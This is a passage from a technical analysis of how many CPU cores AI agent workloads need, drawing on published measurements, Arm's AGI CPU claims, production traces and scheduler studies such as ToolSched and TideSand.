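Choi and colleagues point out that Raj and colleagues inferred a CPU bottleneck mainly from throughput, without directly measuring each task's CPU use. Choi's team measured it, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the model. Zheng and colleagues, who found that coding agents used an average of 13.2% and 7.6% of a core, also recorded how long the tools ran. The last column of this table divides average CPU use by the tools' share of the time to estimate roughly how many cores are busy while a tool runs.

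| Task | Tools' share of time | Average CPU use (cores) | Busy cores while tools run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document questions (Choi and colleagues) | 62% | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| Web search (Choi and colleagues) | 10.5% | 0.14 | 1.3 |
| Coding with Gemini (Choi and colleagues) | 39% | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| Coding with Claude Haiku (Zheng and colleagues) | 20% | 0.13 | 0.7 |
| Coding with GLM (Zheng and colleagues) | 35% | 0.08 | 0.2 |

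Not counting the time to start the sandbox and the agent, tools took a larger share of the time with GLM than with Claude Haiku. Average CPU use was lower with GLM, however, and tasks lasted 10.8 minutes on average, against 5.8 with Haiku. Multiplying the average length by the average CPU use gives about 49 core-seconds per task with GLM and 46 with Haiku. The amount of CPU work was therefore nearly the same, though the latency shares alone would suggest that GLM needed much more.

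A coding tool can run for a long time without using much CPU. One of Choi and colleagues' coding benchmarks wrote so much data that the disk was already close to its maximum speed at one request every two seconds, so the cores often waited for the disk. In *AgentLens*, Hong (2026) ran ten agent frameworks (ready-made software for building agents) on the same 11 coding tasks. A successful package installation took about 4 seconds but used only 1 core-second, probably because the installer spent much of the time downloading.

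Tools took 22% to 43% of the time in Hong's tests, and the median tool call kept between 0.68 and 1.41 cores busy, depending on the framework. Most calls are very short (the median text search took 2.9 milliseconds), and a few long ones account for most of the tool time. Some of these long calls are installations that keep only a quarter of a core busy, so multiplying all tool time by one core would not give a reliable estimate of CPU use.

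Raj and colleagues also measured dynamic energy, the energy a chip uses beyond what it draws when idle, on the Grace system. With one to eight coding tasks running at once, the CPU used only 10% to 16% of the dynamic energy, although tools took up to 65% of the elapsed time. The CPU's share rose to 33% with 128 tasks. For document retrieval, it was 61% regardless of the number of tasks. Energy is an imperfect measure because a busy GPU draws far more power than a busy CPU core, but these results suggest that retrieval keeps the CPU busy, while a single coding task leaves most of it free.

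Some of these measurements give a rough estimate of *s*, the core-seconds per step. Choi and colleagues' coding requests took 21.5 to 95.4 seconds and 7 to 37 rounds. At 0.22 cores, that comes to 0.6 or 0.7 core-seconds per step. The starting example, with 32 requests in progress and 8 seconds of model time per step, would then need about 5 cores per accelerator instead of 32.

The web assistant is at the high end of the range. In a test where Raj and colleagues limited how many requests ran at once, the 72-core Grace system handled about 11 requests a second, so each request used at most about 6.5 core-seconds. Each request makes only one model call, so *s* could be as high as 6.5, and the starting example would need up to 52 cores. Much of that CPU work is summarizing, which another designer might have run on the GPU.

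Orchestration uses very little CPU time. Sreenivasa (2026), in *Held While Waiting*, estimated that a customer-service agent's orchestration software used 5 to 40 milliseconds of CPU time per step, while the model took 2.7 seconds. With 32 such requests in progress, even 40 milliseconds per step would keep less than half a core busy.

### Measuring the inputs together

To use the sizing formula, researchers would have to measure all four of its inputs on one system under a realistic load. Choi and colleagues measured CPU work but could not observe the GPUs running Gemini, so their results don't include the number of requests per accelerator.

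The operating system already counts each process's CPU time, so *s* is the easiest input to obtain. Researchers would add up the CPU time for the sandbox, the agent's software and the head node, then divide the total by the number of model calls. They would have to list work on accelerators and on other companies' servers separately. They would also need many runs, because in Hong's tests about 69% of the variation in CPU time came from neither the framework nor the task.

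Test design can distort these measurements. Sreenivasa first replaced the model with a simple stand-in, which skipped the work of preparing the transcript for sending and so understated CPU use. Starting a timer just before the model call counts the same work as model time. Running steps without the usual waits between them also understated CPU use, because on a desktop computer a step used 1.9 to 4.7 times as much CPU time after a realistic wait as it did without one. Replaying recorded agent runs makes tests repeatable, but *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (2026) acknowledges that this method leaves out the GPU and the CPU work that supports the model.

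The number of requests in progress (*B*) and the model time per step (*L*) have to be measured on an accelerator as busy as it would be in service, because changing one changes the other. When Chang and colleagues let the desktop agent's model process four requests at a time instead of one, the time per token rose from 7 to 30 milliseconds, and total output stayed at roughly 130 to 140 tokens a second. Quadrupling the requests in progress would therefore not have completed more steps per second or required more cores.

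An operator choosing the target utilization, *u*, needs a record of how many cores are busy from moment to moment. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* includes CPU readings taken every second from more than 100 sandboxes. The sandboxes were mostly idle, but their CPU use spiked sharply when tools ran. The operator has to measure all the sandboxes on a server together to learn how often those spikes coincide, and so how many spare cores are needed.

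## Experiments on core count and core speed

Thompson asked Haas whether core count or core speed would matter more, and Haas chose core count. He believes each core may run its own agent, or start a job, finish it independently and "go to sleep". He expects chips with 256 cores and possibly 512, if the memory system can supply that many with data. If he is right, an agent should gain little from a second core, and agents on neighboring cores should hardly slow each other down.

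Awad made a related argument about memory at the launch, when an analyst asked why the AGI CPU lacks simultaneous multithreading (SMT). SMT lets one physical core run two threads, or streams of instructions, that share its resources. According to Arm's transcript, Awad said that agents need undivided memory bandwidth and that the "sweet spot" is four to six gigabytes per second for each process. Tom's Hardware's *Arm moves beyond IP with AGI CPU silicon* reports that the chip's 12 memory channels together deliver more than 800 gigabytes per second, or about 6 per core.

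### One agent with more cores or faster cores

*CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, by Jack Adiletta and colleagues at Brown University, tests how much a single agent gains from better hardware. The researchers recorded a coding agent with a 30-billion-parameter model as it worked on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done through a command line. They then replayed 39 recorded tasks on an Intel Core i9-14900KS, a desktop chip, using only its eight fastest cores and changing one hardware setting at a time. During replay, they replaced the model's response time with an artificial delay, which they subtracted from the results. The remaining CPU-side time averaged about 25 seconds per task, with a median of 11 seconds.

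Going from one core to four, without SMT, cut the average time from 25.35 to 24.21 seconds, a speedup of less than 5%. Going from four to eight saved less than a tenth of a second. Amdahl's law, which relates speedup to the share of a job that can run in parallel, implies that only about 6% of the single-core time could be spread over several cores. One core is therefore nearly enough for this agent, as Haas supposes.

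Clock speed mattered more, but not by much. Raising it from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz, an increase of 120%, made the median task 1.154 times as fast according to the paper. (Its median times without SMT, 12.05 and 10.28 seconds, actually give 1.17.) A simple formula fits the average times well:

average CPU-side time = fixed time + k / clock speed

The results at 2.5 and 5.5 gigahertz give a fixed time of 19.2 seconds and a k of about 22. With these values, the formula predicts 24.1 seconds at 4.5 gigahertz, which is what the researchers measured. About four-fifths of the CPU-side time at that speed would therefore not depend on core speed.

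Slow memory explains little of this fixed time. Halving the memory's speed changed the median by about 1% or less and raised the average by 1% to 3%. Cutting the clock of the uncore, the part of the chip that holds the shared cache and connects the cores to memory, from 4 gigahertz to 1 raised the average by 5%. Most of the 19 seconds was probably spent waiting for downloads, disks or programs that pause on purpose.

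Adiletta and colleagues suggest that chips with fewer but faster cores may suit agents, particularly when only a few run at once. That is good advice for someone running one agent on a workstation, but the same measurements support Haas's preference for many efficient cores when an operator runs thousands of agents. Running the cores at less than half the speed increased the average CPU-side time by only about a fifth, and the whole task would slow by a smaller percentage because the model's part takes the same time.

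Some agents use many cores. Chang and colleagues deliberately picked ten Terminal-Bench tasks that involve expensive code execution and gave each sandbox between 8 and 96 cores. In the three tasks they plot, extra cores cut the time spent in the sandbox enough to shift the bottleneck toward the model. The Brown team may have left out some of the heavier tasks, because it kept only those that its fairly small model had completed without an error of its own. An operator whose customers build large programs can expect a few agents to use dozens of cores for minutes at a time.

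### Eight agents on eight cores

The Brown team also ran several agents, each on its own physical core, which is close to the arrangement Haas describes. This table gives the median CPU-side time per task, with all cores at 4.5 gigahertz.

| Agents, each with its own core | Without SMT (seconds) | With SMT (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.09 | 11.06 |
| 2 | 11.07 | 10.98 |
| 4 | 11.11 | 12.19 |
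| 8 | 13.36 | 12.83 |

Without SMT, four agents ran as fast as one. With eight, each ran at 0.83 times the speed of an agent alone, so eight cores did the work of about 6.6 independent ones. Based on average times, the slowdown was slightly smaller, to 0.87 times. The researchers held the clock speed constant, so a chip that lowers its clock when all its cores are busy would lose more speed. That extra loss should be small on the AGI CPU, which runs at up to 3.7 gigahertz and at 3.5 with every core active, according to Arm's *The agentic inflection point*.

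When the same formula is applied to the eight-agent averages, the fixed part grows from 19.2 seconds to 23.9, while the part that depends on clock speed grows by only half a second at 4.5 gigahertz. The agents seem to have spent most of the extra time waiting for something they shared, which could have been memory, the disk or the network. The experiment can't separate these, but if it was the disk, more cores would not have helped.

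The paper also concludes that eight agents are more sensitive to clock speed than one, because going from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz made the median task 1.341 times as fast with eight agents. But the average speedups were similar, 1.19 with eight agents and 1.21 with one, so the conclusion is less secure than the medians suggest.

The slowdown is probably worse than it would be in a CPU rack, because the software that serves the model shared the eight cores with the agents. In a data center, that software would run on the head node. Even so, one core per agent is optimistic if the operator expects every agent to run as fast as it would alone.

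### SMT and memory bandwidth

Awad granted that SMT makes sense for programs that need little bandwidth and often wait, since one thread can use the core while the other is stalled. SMT can fill gaps of around 100 nanoseconds, when a thread is waiting for data from memory. An agent waits seconds for its model, and the operating system can give the core to another agent in that time without SMT. Whether SMT helps agents therefore depends on what their tools do while running.

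If the AGI CPU ran two busy threads per core, each would get about 3 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, below Awad's range, instead of 6. But the chip's total bandwidth would be the same, and an operator that has SMT can leave the second thread unused, so lacking SMT is not an advantage in itself. Awad has a better argument when he compares the AGI CPU with Intel's Sierra Forest and Clearwater Forest, which also lack SMT. He said Intel had concentrated on fitting in as many cores as possible, and he told the questioner to look at those chips' memory bandwidth.

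The Brown measurements are inconclusive. SMT made the median task 10% slower with four agents and 4% faster with eight. With eight agents and the uncore slowed to 1 gigahertz, SMT made the median task 3% slower. That would fit Awad's view that threads slow down when they compete for a slow path to memory, but differences this small could easily be chance in a set of 39 tasks. Both threads on a core also went to the same agent. A direct test would put 16 agents on eight cores and count how many tasks they finished per hour with and without SMT.

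The memory tests don't cover Awad's range either. At full speed, the two memory channels in the tests could deliver at most about 77 gigabytes per second. A single agent had all of that, or 38 gigabytes per second when the researchers halved the speed. Eight agents at full speed had nearly 10 each. Eight agents on the slower memory would have had about 4.8 each, which is inside Awad's range, but Adiletta and colleagues didn't test that combination. Awad gave no measurement for his figure.

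Tests on a desktop chip also can't show how contention grows on a server chip with 17 times as many cores. The AGI CPU has only six times as many memory channels, so each core's share of the bandwidth is about a third smaller than on the desktop chip. An agent on one of its two pieces of silicon may also have to fetch data through the other, over a link that Arm said at the Hot Chips conference carries 2 terabytes per second. The slowdown at full load could be larger or smaller than the Brown team's 17%, and measuring it would require running more than a hundred agents on the chip itself.

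### When many agents share a few cores

On a cloud machine with 24 vCPUs, Choi and colleagues sent one new request every two seconds and varied the number of cores available to the tools from two to eight. They also slowed the language model's recorded responses by a factor of two or three. The table gives the speedup from having eight cores instead of two.

| Task | Normal model speed | Half speed | One-third speed |
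|---|---|---|---|
| Document questions (HotpotQA) | 13.0× | 10.3× | 8.9× |
| Coding (SWE-bench) | 1.88× | 1.25× | 1.09× |
| Web search (BFCLv4) | 1.04× | 1.03× | 1.02× |

Four times as many cores can't normally make the computing itself 13 times as fast, so most of the gain on HotpotQA must come from shorter queues. Suppose each question needs 5 core-seconds and one arrives every two seconds. That load would keep 2.5 cores busy, so with only two cores the backlog would keep growing, and after ten minutes a new question would wait 150 seconds before its search began. With eight cores there would be almost no wait. The 13× gain therefore applies to a machine with too few cores for its load, and an operator that already has enough would gain very little from adding more.

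For coding, extra cores helped most when the model was fast, because more tool runs then overlapped. With two cores, the tools hit their CPU limit in 78% of scheduling periods when the model ran at normal speed, and in 41% when it ran at a third of that speed.

The same machine could also run far more than one agent per core. In a separate test, raising the rate to six requests per second didn't noticeably change the latency of APPS, a set of short programming problems. Each coding request took at least 21.5 seconds, so at least about 129 agents must have been in progress at once, or more than five per vCPU. SWE-bench reached the machine's CPU limit at two requests per second, with at least 43 agents in progress, and document search reached it at one request per second.

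Operators can shorten some queues without buying cores. Choi and colleagues tried a rule called tool admission, which lets only as many tools run at once as there are cores and makes the others wait. HotpotQA became 3.23 times as fast on average. Part of the speedup comes from letting some tools finish early. Ten one-second searches that share a single core equally all finish after about ten seconds, but they finish after 5.5 seconds on average if they run in turn. Running fewer searches at once may also reduce competition for cache and memory.

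The same rule made SWE-bench 2.76 times slower. A long coding command waiting for a disk can occupy a place without using its core, while short commands that could have finished immediately wait behind it.

Moving cores between tasks worked better for a mixture of agents. With six cores, the researchers gave three to document questions, two to coding and one to web search, instead of two each, and applied tool admission to the document questions. Average latency fell by 32%, although web search became 28% slower. With 12 cores divided in the same proportions, average latency fell by 23% and web search barely slowed. A fixed rule of one core per agent would prevent such reductions, because a web-search agent would hold a core it barely used while document searches queued.

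Sharing cores can slow agents down. Chang and colleagues measured this by running the same software-installation task in eight sandboxes at once. The task took 54 seconds on average with 16 CPUs reserved for each sandbox, and 66 seconds, or 22% longer, when all eight shared the full 128. The Brown team also found that agents ran faster on their own cores than on a shared pool. Both tests are unfavorable to sharing because the agents all start together, and in Chang's test they also do the same work at the same time. For agents that use a tenth of a core on average, as Zheng and colleagues found, an operator would save far more by sharing cores than it would lose from the slowdown Chang measured.

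### Tests of the AGI CPU

When Arm launched the AGI CPU, it promised more than twice the performance per rack of comparable x86 systems, a figure based on estimates, according to a footnote in Arm's product brief. In test results from October, the chip led AMD's EPYC 9755 by an average of 20% across seven agent workloads, according to Uko (2026) in *Arm says its AGI CPU delivers nearly 2X the performance per rack*. The near-doubling per rack is modeled. If one chip is 1.2 times as fast and the rack is 1.99 times as fast, the modeled Arm rack must hold about two-thirds more chips. Most of the advantage therefore comes from fitting more CPUs into the same power budget. In the same tests, the AGI CPU created sandboxes up to 45% faster than AMD's EPYC 9965, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Arm fits up to 23 AGI CPU servers*.

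Signal65, an outside analysis firm, wrote the comparison, but it used a method that Arm developed with Fujitsu, Meta and OpenAI, and Meta and OpenAI are customers for the chip. 郑 notes in *GPU被CPU拖慢？* that AMD and Intel have their own agent tests, and that benchmark gains still have to be confirmed in real use. The results also can't settle the argument about SMT, because the Arm and AMD chips differ in many other ways.

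Nvidia cites tests by the hardware site Phoronix in which its Vera CPU, a rival to the AGI CPU, was 1.5 times as fast overall as a recent 128-core x86 processor. No comparable outside test of the AGI CPU appears to be public. Tom's Hardware has started work on a benchmark that could fill the gap. *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI* (Roach, 2026) describes an attempt to measure agent throughput without a GPU. Such a test could rank CPUs, but it couldn't show how many cores each accelerator needs.

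Arm's advice on agents per core has become more specific since the launch. Ravi Malhotra, who directs solution architecture for Arm's cloud AI business, said in October that one or two agents per core may be enough for coding work like SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, and that more could delay responses beyond what customers were promised. He said personal assistants and business automation can have more agents per core (陶, 2026, *智能体AI重写CPU考卷*). By that advice, Haas's one core per agent is the top of the range for coding agents and more than lighter agents need.

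## What deployed systems show

Most laboratory tests begin each step as soon as the previous one ends, but people who use agents at work stop to read the answer, go to a meeting or leave a permission request unanswered overnight. Chang and colleagues therefore added 24-hour records from three deployed services, covering 178,799 sessions, to their controlled tests. An agent that answers questions by searching the web accounted for 141,376 sessions (79%), a coding agent for 35,037, and an office assistant for 2,386.

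The search agent made about 2.6 searches per session, and the average search took 1.35 seconds. Searching took a median of 35% of a session's elapsed time, but the agent spent that time waiting for an outside search service. The most common kind of session therefore put little load on the operator's own CPUs. In addition, 67% of the searches used a query that came up more than once that day.

### Sessions that wait for people

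Chang and colleagues examined long waits only in the coding agent's sessions. The median session spent 20% of its lifetime running the model or a tool, and 70% of sessions spent less than half. Most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, but some lasted all night. The service kept each session's sandbox during these pauses because the agent would need its files and running programs when the user came back.

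By a rough calculation, a server running coding agents would run out of memory before CPU capacity. If an hour-long session is active for 12 minutes and uses an average of 0.13 cores during that time, the higher of the two figures for coding agents in *AgentCgroup*, it averages 0.026 cores over the hour. A server with 512 gigabytes of memory fits 640 sandboxes at their median peak of 0.8 gigabytes, and together they would keep about 17 cores busy. If the server has 128 cores, its CPU utilization would be 13% when memory runs out.

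This estimate probably overstates the memory problem, because a waiting sandbox usually needs less memory than it does at its peak. It also leaves out the few sessions that compile large programs. But CPU use would have to be almost eight times higher before the cores ran out too.

If the operator buys more servers to get more memory, Haas could be right that agents increase demand for CPUs even though the existing cores are mostly idle. But the operator could instead add memory to each server or move waiting sandboxes to disk, neither of which requires another CPU.

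Pauses also add work for the accelerators. The coding service deleted a session's KV cache after five minutes without use, and 59% of sessions lost their cache at least once. The accelerators had to process the transcript again when the user returned. Using the prices of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Chang and colleagues estimated that these deletions caused 31.5% of the sessions' total token cost. The extra work falls almost entirely on accelerators, so it lowers the number of CPU cores needed for each accelerator.

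### Short bursts on mostly idle machines

*Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* reports that commercial sandboxes, each holding both the agent's software and its tools, were mostly idle. The researchers rescaled the production readings to protect the operator's data, so nobody can convert them into core counts. They also took those readings only once a minute, which can miss a burst that lasts a few seconds. In separate controlled tests with a reading every second, the CPU was idle more than 80% of the time overall, but less than 20% of the time while a tool was running.

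For *Architectural Implications of Agentic AI Workflows* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Microsoft Azure and the University of Texas at Austin used production data from Microsoft's cloud and experiments with open-source agents, according to Network World's *Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design*. They found that both CPUs and GPUs were underused but had short bursts close to saturation, according to *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*. *Ready Cohorts* (2026) adds that they found orchestration on the critical path, which means a delay in this CPU work delays the whole task.

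The low average alone suggests that operators have too many CPUs, while the bursts alone suggest too few. How many they need depends largely on how many agents share the same cores. Suppose each agent keeps one core busy 10% of the time, at random moments, and the operator wants enough cores to meet demand 99.9% of the time.

| Agents sharing the cores | Average busy cores | Cores needed | Average utilization |
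|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | about 1,095 | 91% |

Ten agents need half a core each, while 10,000 need only about a ninth of a core each, because in a large group some agents start a burst as others finish. Bursts are therefore a good reason for a company with a few agents on its own server to buy spare cores, but a weaker reason for a large cloud provider unless the agents' bursts coincide. Office hours make bursts coincide to some extent, and some kinds of model training do so much more.

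### A platform with more than 10,000 GPUs

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure*, studied an agent platform that runs on more than 10,000 GPUs. Its agents write and test code, analyze data and do office work. The team, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and the Chinese company Ant Group, analyzed a two-week sample of 11.7 million model requests from 948,400 sessions.

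The sample partly supports Haas's argument that agents load data centers around the clock. People started 64% of the tasks, mostly during the working day. Automatic triggers started the other 36%, which were spread more evenly over 24 hours. But the automatic tasks were lighter. Their median duration was 8 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for tasks that people started, and their requests had about half as much input. Of the recurring automatic tasks, 88% belonged to groups that typically ran at least every half hour, so many were probably routine checks.

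Commands made up 52% of all tool calls, searching and reading files 29%, and editing or writing files 8%. The large share of commands looks promising for Haas because they include builds and tests that can occupy many cores, but a command that lists a folder counts the same as one that compiles a web browser. Most tool calls must have been short, since the typical gap between one model request and the next was about a second. But in 12% of the tasks whose requests ran one after another, a single gap took up more than half of the task's time, and 59% of these gaps included a command. Gaps can also include waiting, so neither their length nor the number of commands measures CPU work.

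For agents that use one core at a time, the times give a rough upper limit on the number of cores needed per accelerator. In tasks with at least 16 requests in a row, a typical request took 6.5 seconds and the gap after it 5.1 seconds. An accelerator with 32 requests in progress, as in the earlier sizing examples, would finish about 4.9 steps a second. If each gap kept one core fully busy, about 25 cores would be in use at once, and a target utilization of 50% would require 50 cores per accelerator. The real figure is probably much lower, because tools often wait for disks, networks and people. Agents that run large builds on many cores could exceed this limit.

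The limit would also be lower if agents' long transcripts left enough memory for fewer than 32 requests. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure* compares context lengths for agents and ordinary conversations on Ant Group's production platform. With one fairly small model, 25 gigabytes of accelerator memory could hold the caches of about 176 conversational requests but only 40 agent requests.

Zheng, Jiang and colleagues also found that requests on weekday nights fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, while GPU utilization fell only from 74.8% to 61.4%. Each hour of busy GPU time therefore handled about a fifth as many requests at night as during the day. This is probably because a GPU counts as busy whether it is generating tokens for three users or thirty, although other work on the cluster could also have kept the GPUs occupied. If tool calls fell along with requests, most of the CPU cores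 needed to handle them in the afternoon would have been idle at night. High GPU utilization is thus poor evidence of high CPU demand.

Arm later also attributed CPU load to large numbers of agents running at once. On this platform, a single user's work rarely ran in parallel. When a session branched into separate lines of work, the model requests on different branches overlapped in only 0.225% of the pairs examined. High loads would have come mainly from many users working at the same time.

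### The cluster with a thousand cores per GPU

One published cluster seems to support Haas's argument very strongly. *SwarmX* (Huang, Su et al., 2026), by researchers at the Chinese company Tencent and the University of Edinburgh, describes a scheduler that decides where requests run in Tencent's data centers. The paper gives the size of the deployment as nearly 1,000 GPUs (320 Nvidia H20s and 560 L20s, or 880 in total) and, in different places, "one million" or "several million" CPU cores. One million cores would be about 1,140 per GPU, and three million would be about 3,400. Arm's estimate for data centers before agents works out to 50 to 60 cores per accelerator.

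Tencent's ratio of a million CPU cores to 880 GPUs does not show how many CPUs agents need, because the cores and the GPUs run different services. The million cores convert video files from one format to another. That service uses only CPUs, and Huang and colleagues call it "not AI-native". The 880 GPUs run a service that uses AI models to recognize and analyze content. A third service reads text in videos on tens of thousands of CPU cores. All three use the same scheduler, but the video converter would need its million cores even if Tencent had no GPUs. The coding agents in the paper ran on a different cluster, with 128 GPUs.

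The figure is easy to misread without these details. Adiletta and colleagues, for example, describe SwarmX as running on nearly one million CPU cores and 1,000 GPUs, but don't say what the cores do.

In a remark about two years of running SwarmX, Huang and colleagues write that application teams valued being able to avoid adding GPU copies of a model when CPU work was the real bottleneck. This is better evidence for Haas because it shows that CPU shortages occur in production and that operators can mistake them for GPU shortages. The remark doesn't establish how often this happens or whether agents were the cause.

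### Agents on Harvard's research cluster

Agents on Harvard University's research cluster can choose between CPUs and GPUs for their jobs. The cluster has more than 122,000 CPU cores and 2,000 GPUs. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) covers its use from 7 July to 1 August 2026. Agents made up 19.5% of the users in its comparison and submitted 55.8% of the jobs, but used 29.1% of CPU core-hours and 42.7% of GPU-hours.

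It is not entirely clear whose activity these shares measure. Agents and people use the same accounts, so the researchers had to infer who was acting. They labeled a program on the cluster's login computers as agent activity if a known agent, such as Claude Code or Codex, had started it, directly or through other programs. They labeled it as human if it came from an interactive terminal with no agent involved, and left out everything else. The paper's main text gives the shares as those of the agents themselves, but its abstract gives them as those of users who run agents, which could include jobs that these users submitted by hand.

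Under either definition, agents' work relied more on GPUs than people's did. Agents' share of core-hours divided by their share of GPU-hours was 0.68, compared with 1.24 for people, so agents used about 45% fewer CPU core-hours per GPU-hour. One would expect the reverse if agents simply brought more CPU work.

The models behind these coding agents normally run in their vendors' data centers, so Harvard's GPU-hours come mainly from the jobs that agents submitted, such as training a neural network. In Haas's account, accelerators generate the tokens and CPUs do the work that follows, but at Harvard much of that work also ran on GPUs.

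The agents may not have caused the difference. Researchers who work on machine learning need GPUs and are probably quicker to adopt coding agents, while many groups that run long-established simulations need mostly CPUs. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups of users differ. Comparing the same researchers before and after they adopted agents would provide much better evidence, and could also show whether agents increased total use or only submitted jobs that people would have submitted anyway.

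The high share of job submissions is a poor measure of demand for CPUs, because agents used about a third as many core-hours per submission as people did. A third of the agents' jobs finished within a minute, compared with 9% of people's, and agents canceled 10.3% of their jobs, compared with 2.3% for people. They seem to have used many small jobs to test whether a script worked. Core-hours on such a cluster usually count all the cores a job has reserved, including idle ones, so even the 29.1% figure does not measure work done.

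Agents also issued commands about 21 times as often as people. Many of these commands read a few lines of a file or searched folders, which puts more load on the shared storage than on the CPU. The agents' programs also stayed open longer, with a median age of 7.5 days compared with 3.6 days for people's. Like the waiting sandboxes in Chang's records, they could take up memory for days while doing little computing.

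### Training agents in thousands of sandboxes

Reinforcement learning is probably the strongest case for large CPU fleets. A laboratory gives a model a task, such as fixing a bug, and has it make several attempts, each in its own sandbox. A program scores the attempts, often by running tests, and the training software adjusts the model to make the successful actions more likely. No user steps away mid-task, so the sandboxes are active for much more of their lifetime than those of a commercial coding service. The laboratory also has to supply all of the sandboxes, since none of the work runs on a customer's laptop.

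The number of sandboxes grows quickly because the model makes many attempts at many tasks. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory uses 512 GPUs to train on 512 tasks at a time, with 16 attempts at each, which requires 8,192 sandboxes. Each attempt uses 48 core-seconds, about the amount per task in *AgentCgroup*, and its final tests use another 60. If the round takes 15 minutes, about 980 cores are busy on average, or fewer than two per GPU. The head nodes may already have that many to spare.

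The peak can be far higher than this average. If every attempt reaches its final one-minute test at the same time, the tests occupy 8,192 cores, or 16 per GPU. With only 2,048 cores, the tests take four minutes instead of one, and the GPUs may sit idle for the extra three. At the invented prices used earlier, $4 an hour for a GPU and $0.02 for a core, that idle time would cost about $102. Adding 6,144 cores would prevent the delay and cost about $31 for the 15-minute round.

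At the cloud prices that Chung and colleagues cite, with two vCPUs to a core, the same comparison is much closer, at about $176 for the idle GPUs and $154 for the cores. Attempts also rarely finish together, because some tasks take much longer than others. A laboratory can smooth the load further by starting new attempts as old ones finish, which moves its need for cores back towards the average, but the model then learns from some attempts made by a slightly outdated version of itself.

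Several companies have published the number of sandboxes they run for training. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI said in its 2025 technical report on the model Kimi K2 that its system supported more than 10,000 at once. When Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3-Coder the same year, it reported running 20,000 on Alibaba's cloud. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, said later in 2025 that training its Composer model required hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. The largest training runs of 2026 may well use more.

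These are counts of sandboxes, and the number of busy cores could be much smaller. If 200,000 sandboxes used an average of 0.13 cores each, they would keep 26,000 cores busy. At 0.8 gigabytes each, they would need 160 terabytes of memory, which would fill more than 300 servers with 512 gigabytes each. Even one core per sandbox would mean only 200,000 cores, less than 1% of the 30 million that Arm estimates a one-gigawatt AI data center held before agents. But a single training run may use only a small part of such a data center's accelerators, so the run's ratio of cores to accelerators could still be high.

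## Software that reduces the number of CPUs needed

Software might let operators run many more agents on the CPUs they already own, because production records show that the cores running agents' tools are idle most of the time. Haas assumes instead that more CPU work requires more CPUs. In the formula for cores per accelerator, (B / L) × s / u, better scheduling raises u, the fraction of time the cores are busy, and other software lowers s, the CPU work in each step.

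### Scheduling one command at a time

Suppose an agent's task lasts ten minutes and includes a 30-second build that uses four cores. An operator that reserves four cores for the whole task sets aside 2,400 core-seconds, and the build uses 120 of them, or 5%. If the operator reserves the cores only for the build, other agents can use them for the remaining nine and a half minutes.

*ToolSched* (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler built for a machine shared by several agents. With each command, an agent must send an estimate of the memory, CPU and disk access the command needs. The scheduler queues the command and starts it only when enough memory is free. It is less strict about CPU and disk, because a shortage of those slows a command down, while a shortage of memory can make it fail. The wait doesn't change what the agent does next, because a delayed command and a slow one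 look the same to the model.

The agents' estimates of CPU use were wrong by about one core on average. The scheduler reduced the error to 0.14 cores by comparing earlier estimates with actual use. When a command still ran out of memory, the scheduler stopped it, restored the sandbox's files if necessary and tried again later. It restored a sandbox for only 9 of 1,946 commands.

The researchers ran 75 Terminal-Bench tasks on a machine with eight cores and 4 gigabytes of memory.

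| Method | Tasks completed | Total time (seconds) | Commands per second | Mean CPU utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scheduling | 64 | 3,392 | 0.462 | 5.2% |
| Peak needs reserved for each whole task | 75 | 6,837 | 0.285 | 4.6% |
| ToolSched | 75 | 3,254 | 0.598 | 14.8% |

If nothing else changes, raising utilization u from 5% to 15% cuts the number of cores needed by two thirds. The earlier example keeps 16 cores busy per accelerator, which requires 320 cores at 5% utilization and 107 at 15%.

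The saving in the test was smaller. ToolSched finished the same 75 tasks in 48% of the time that whole-task reservation took, so about half as many machines could do the same work. Utilization rose by more than this because, judging by the averages, ToolSched used about 1.5 times as much CPU time for the same tasks. Some of the extra time may have gone into copying the sandbox's files before every command. Compared with no scheduling, ToolSched completed 29% more commands per second, so an operator would need about 23% fewer machines.

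The test machine also had only half a gigabyte of memory per core, while a server with 128 cores and 512 gigabytes of memory has four gigabytes per core. With that much memory, more tasks could run at once without a scheduler, so the gain from ToolSched would probably be smaller.

### Leaving room for bursts

A scheduler can't safely keep every core busy, because nobody knows exactly how much CPU a command will need. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by controlling when each command starts. Its software intercepts the model's replies and holds back any reply containing a potentially heavy command until the command's predicted CPU use fits within 70% of the server's cores.

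On a 64-core server, this approach completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per hour as strict reservation, which admits a sandbox only when its full CPU and memory allowance is free. An operator using strict reservation could do the same work with 10% to 26% of its servers. But many operators have already achieved part of this reduction. According to Li and colleagues, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek admits sandboxes based on measured use, and the cloud company Modal lets them use spare CPU capacity beyond what they have reserved.

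Filling the remaining 30% of the cores can distort speed measurements. On AlgoTune, a benchmark in which agents try to make programs run faster, CPU use in one model's sandboxes peaked at about 25 times its average. The researchers rescored the agents' finished programs under different policies. On a server that admitted sandboxes without controlling their bursts, the scores differed by an average of 77% from those under strict reservation. With TideSand, the average difference was 4%. An agent that gets a wrong speed measurement may discard a good program in favor of a worse one.

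Most coding agents don't depend on exact timing, and a slow test still gives them the right answer. Uncontrolled CPU sharing sometimes completed more tool calls than TideSand, so an operator running mostly ordinary coding agents could reasonably keep less spare CPU capacity. Agents that tune software need more spare capacity, as do customers who have paid for a guaranteed speed.

### Fitting more agents into memory

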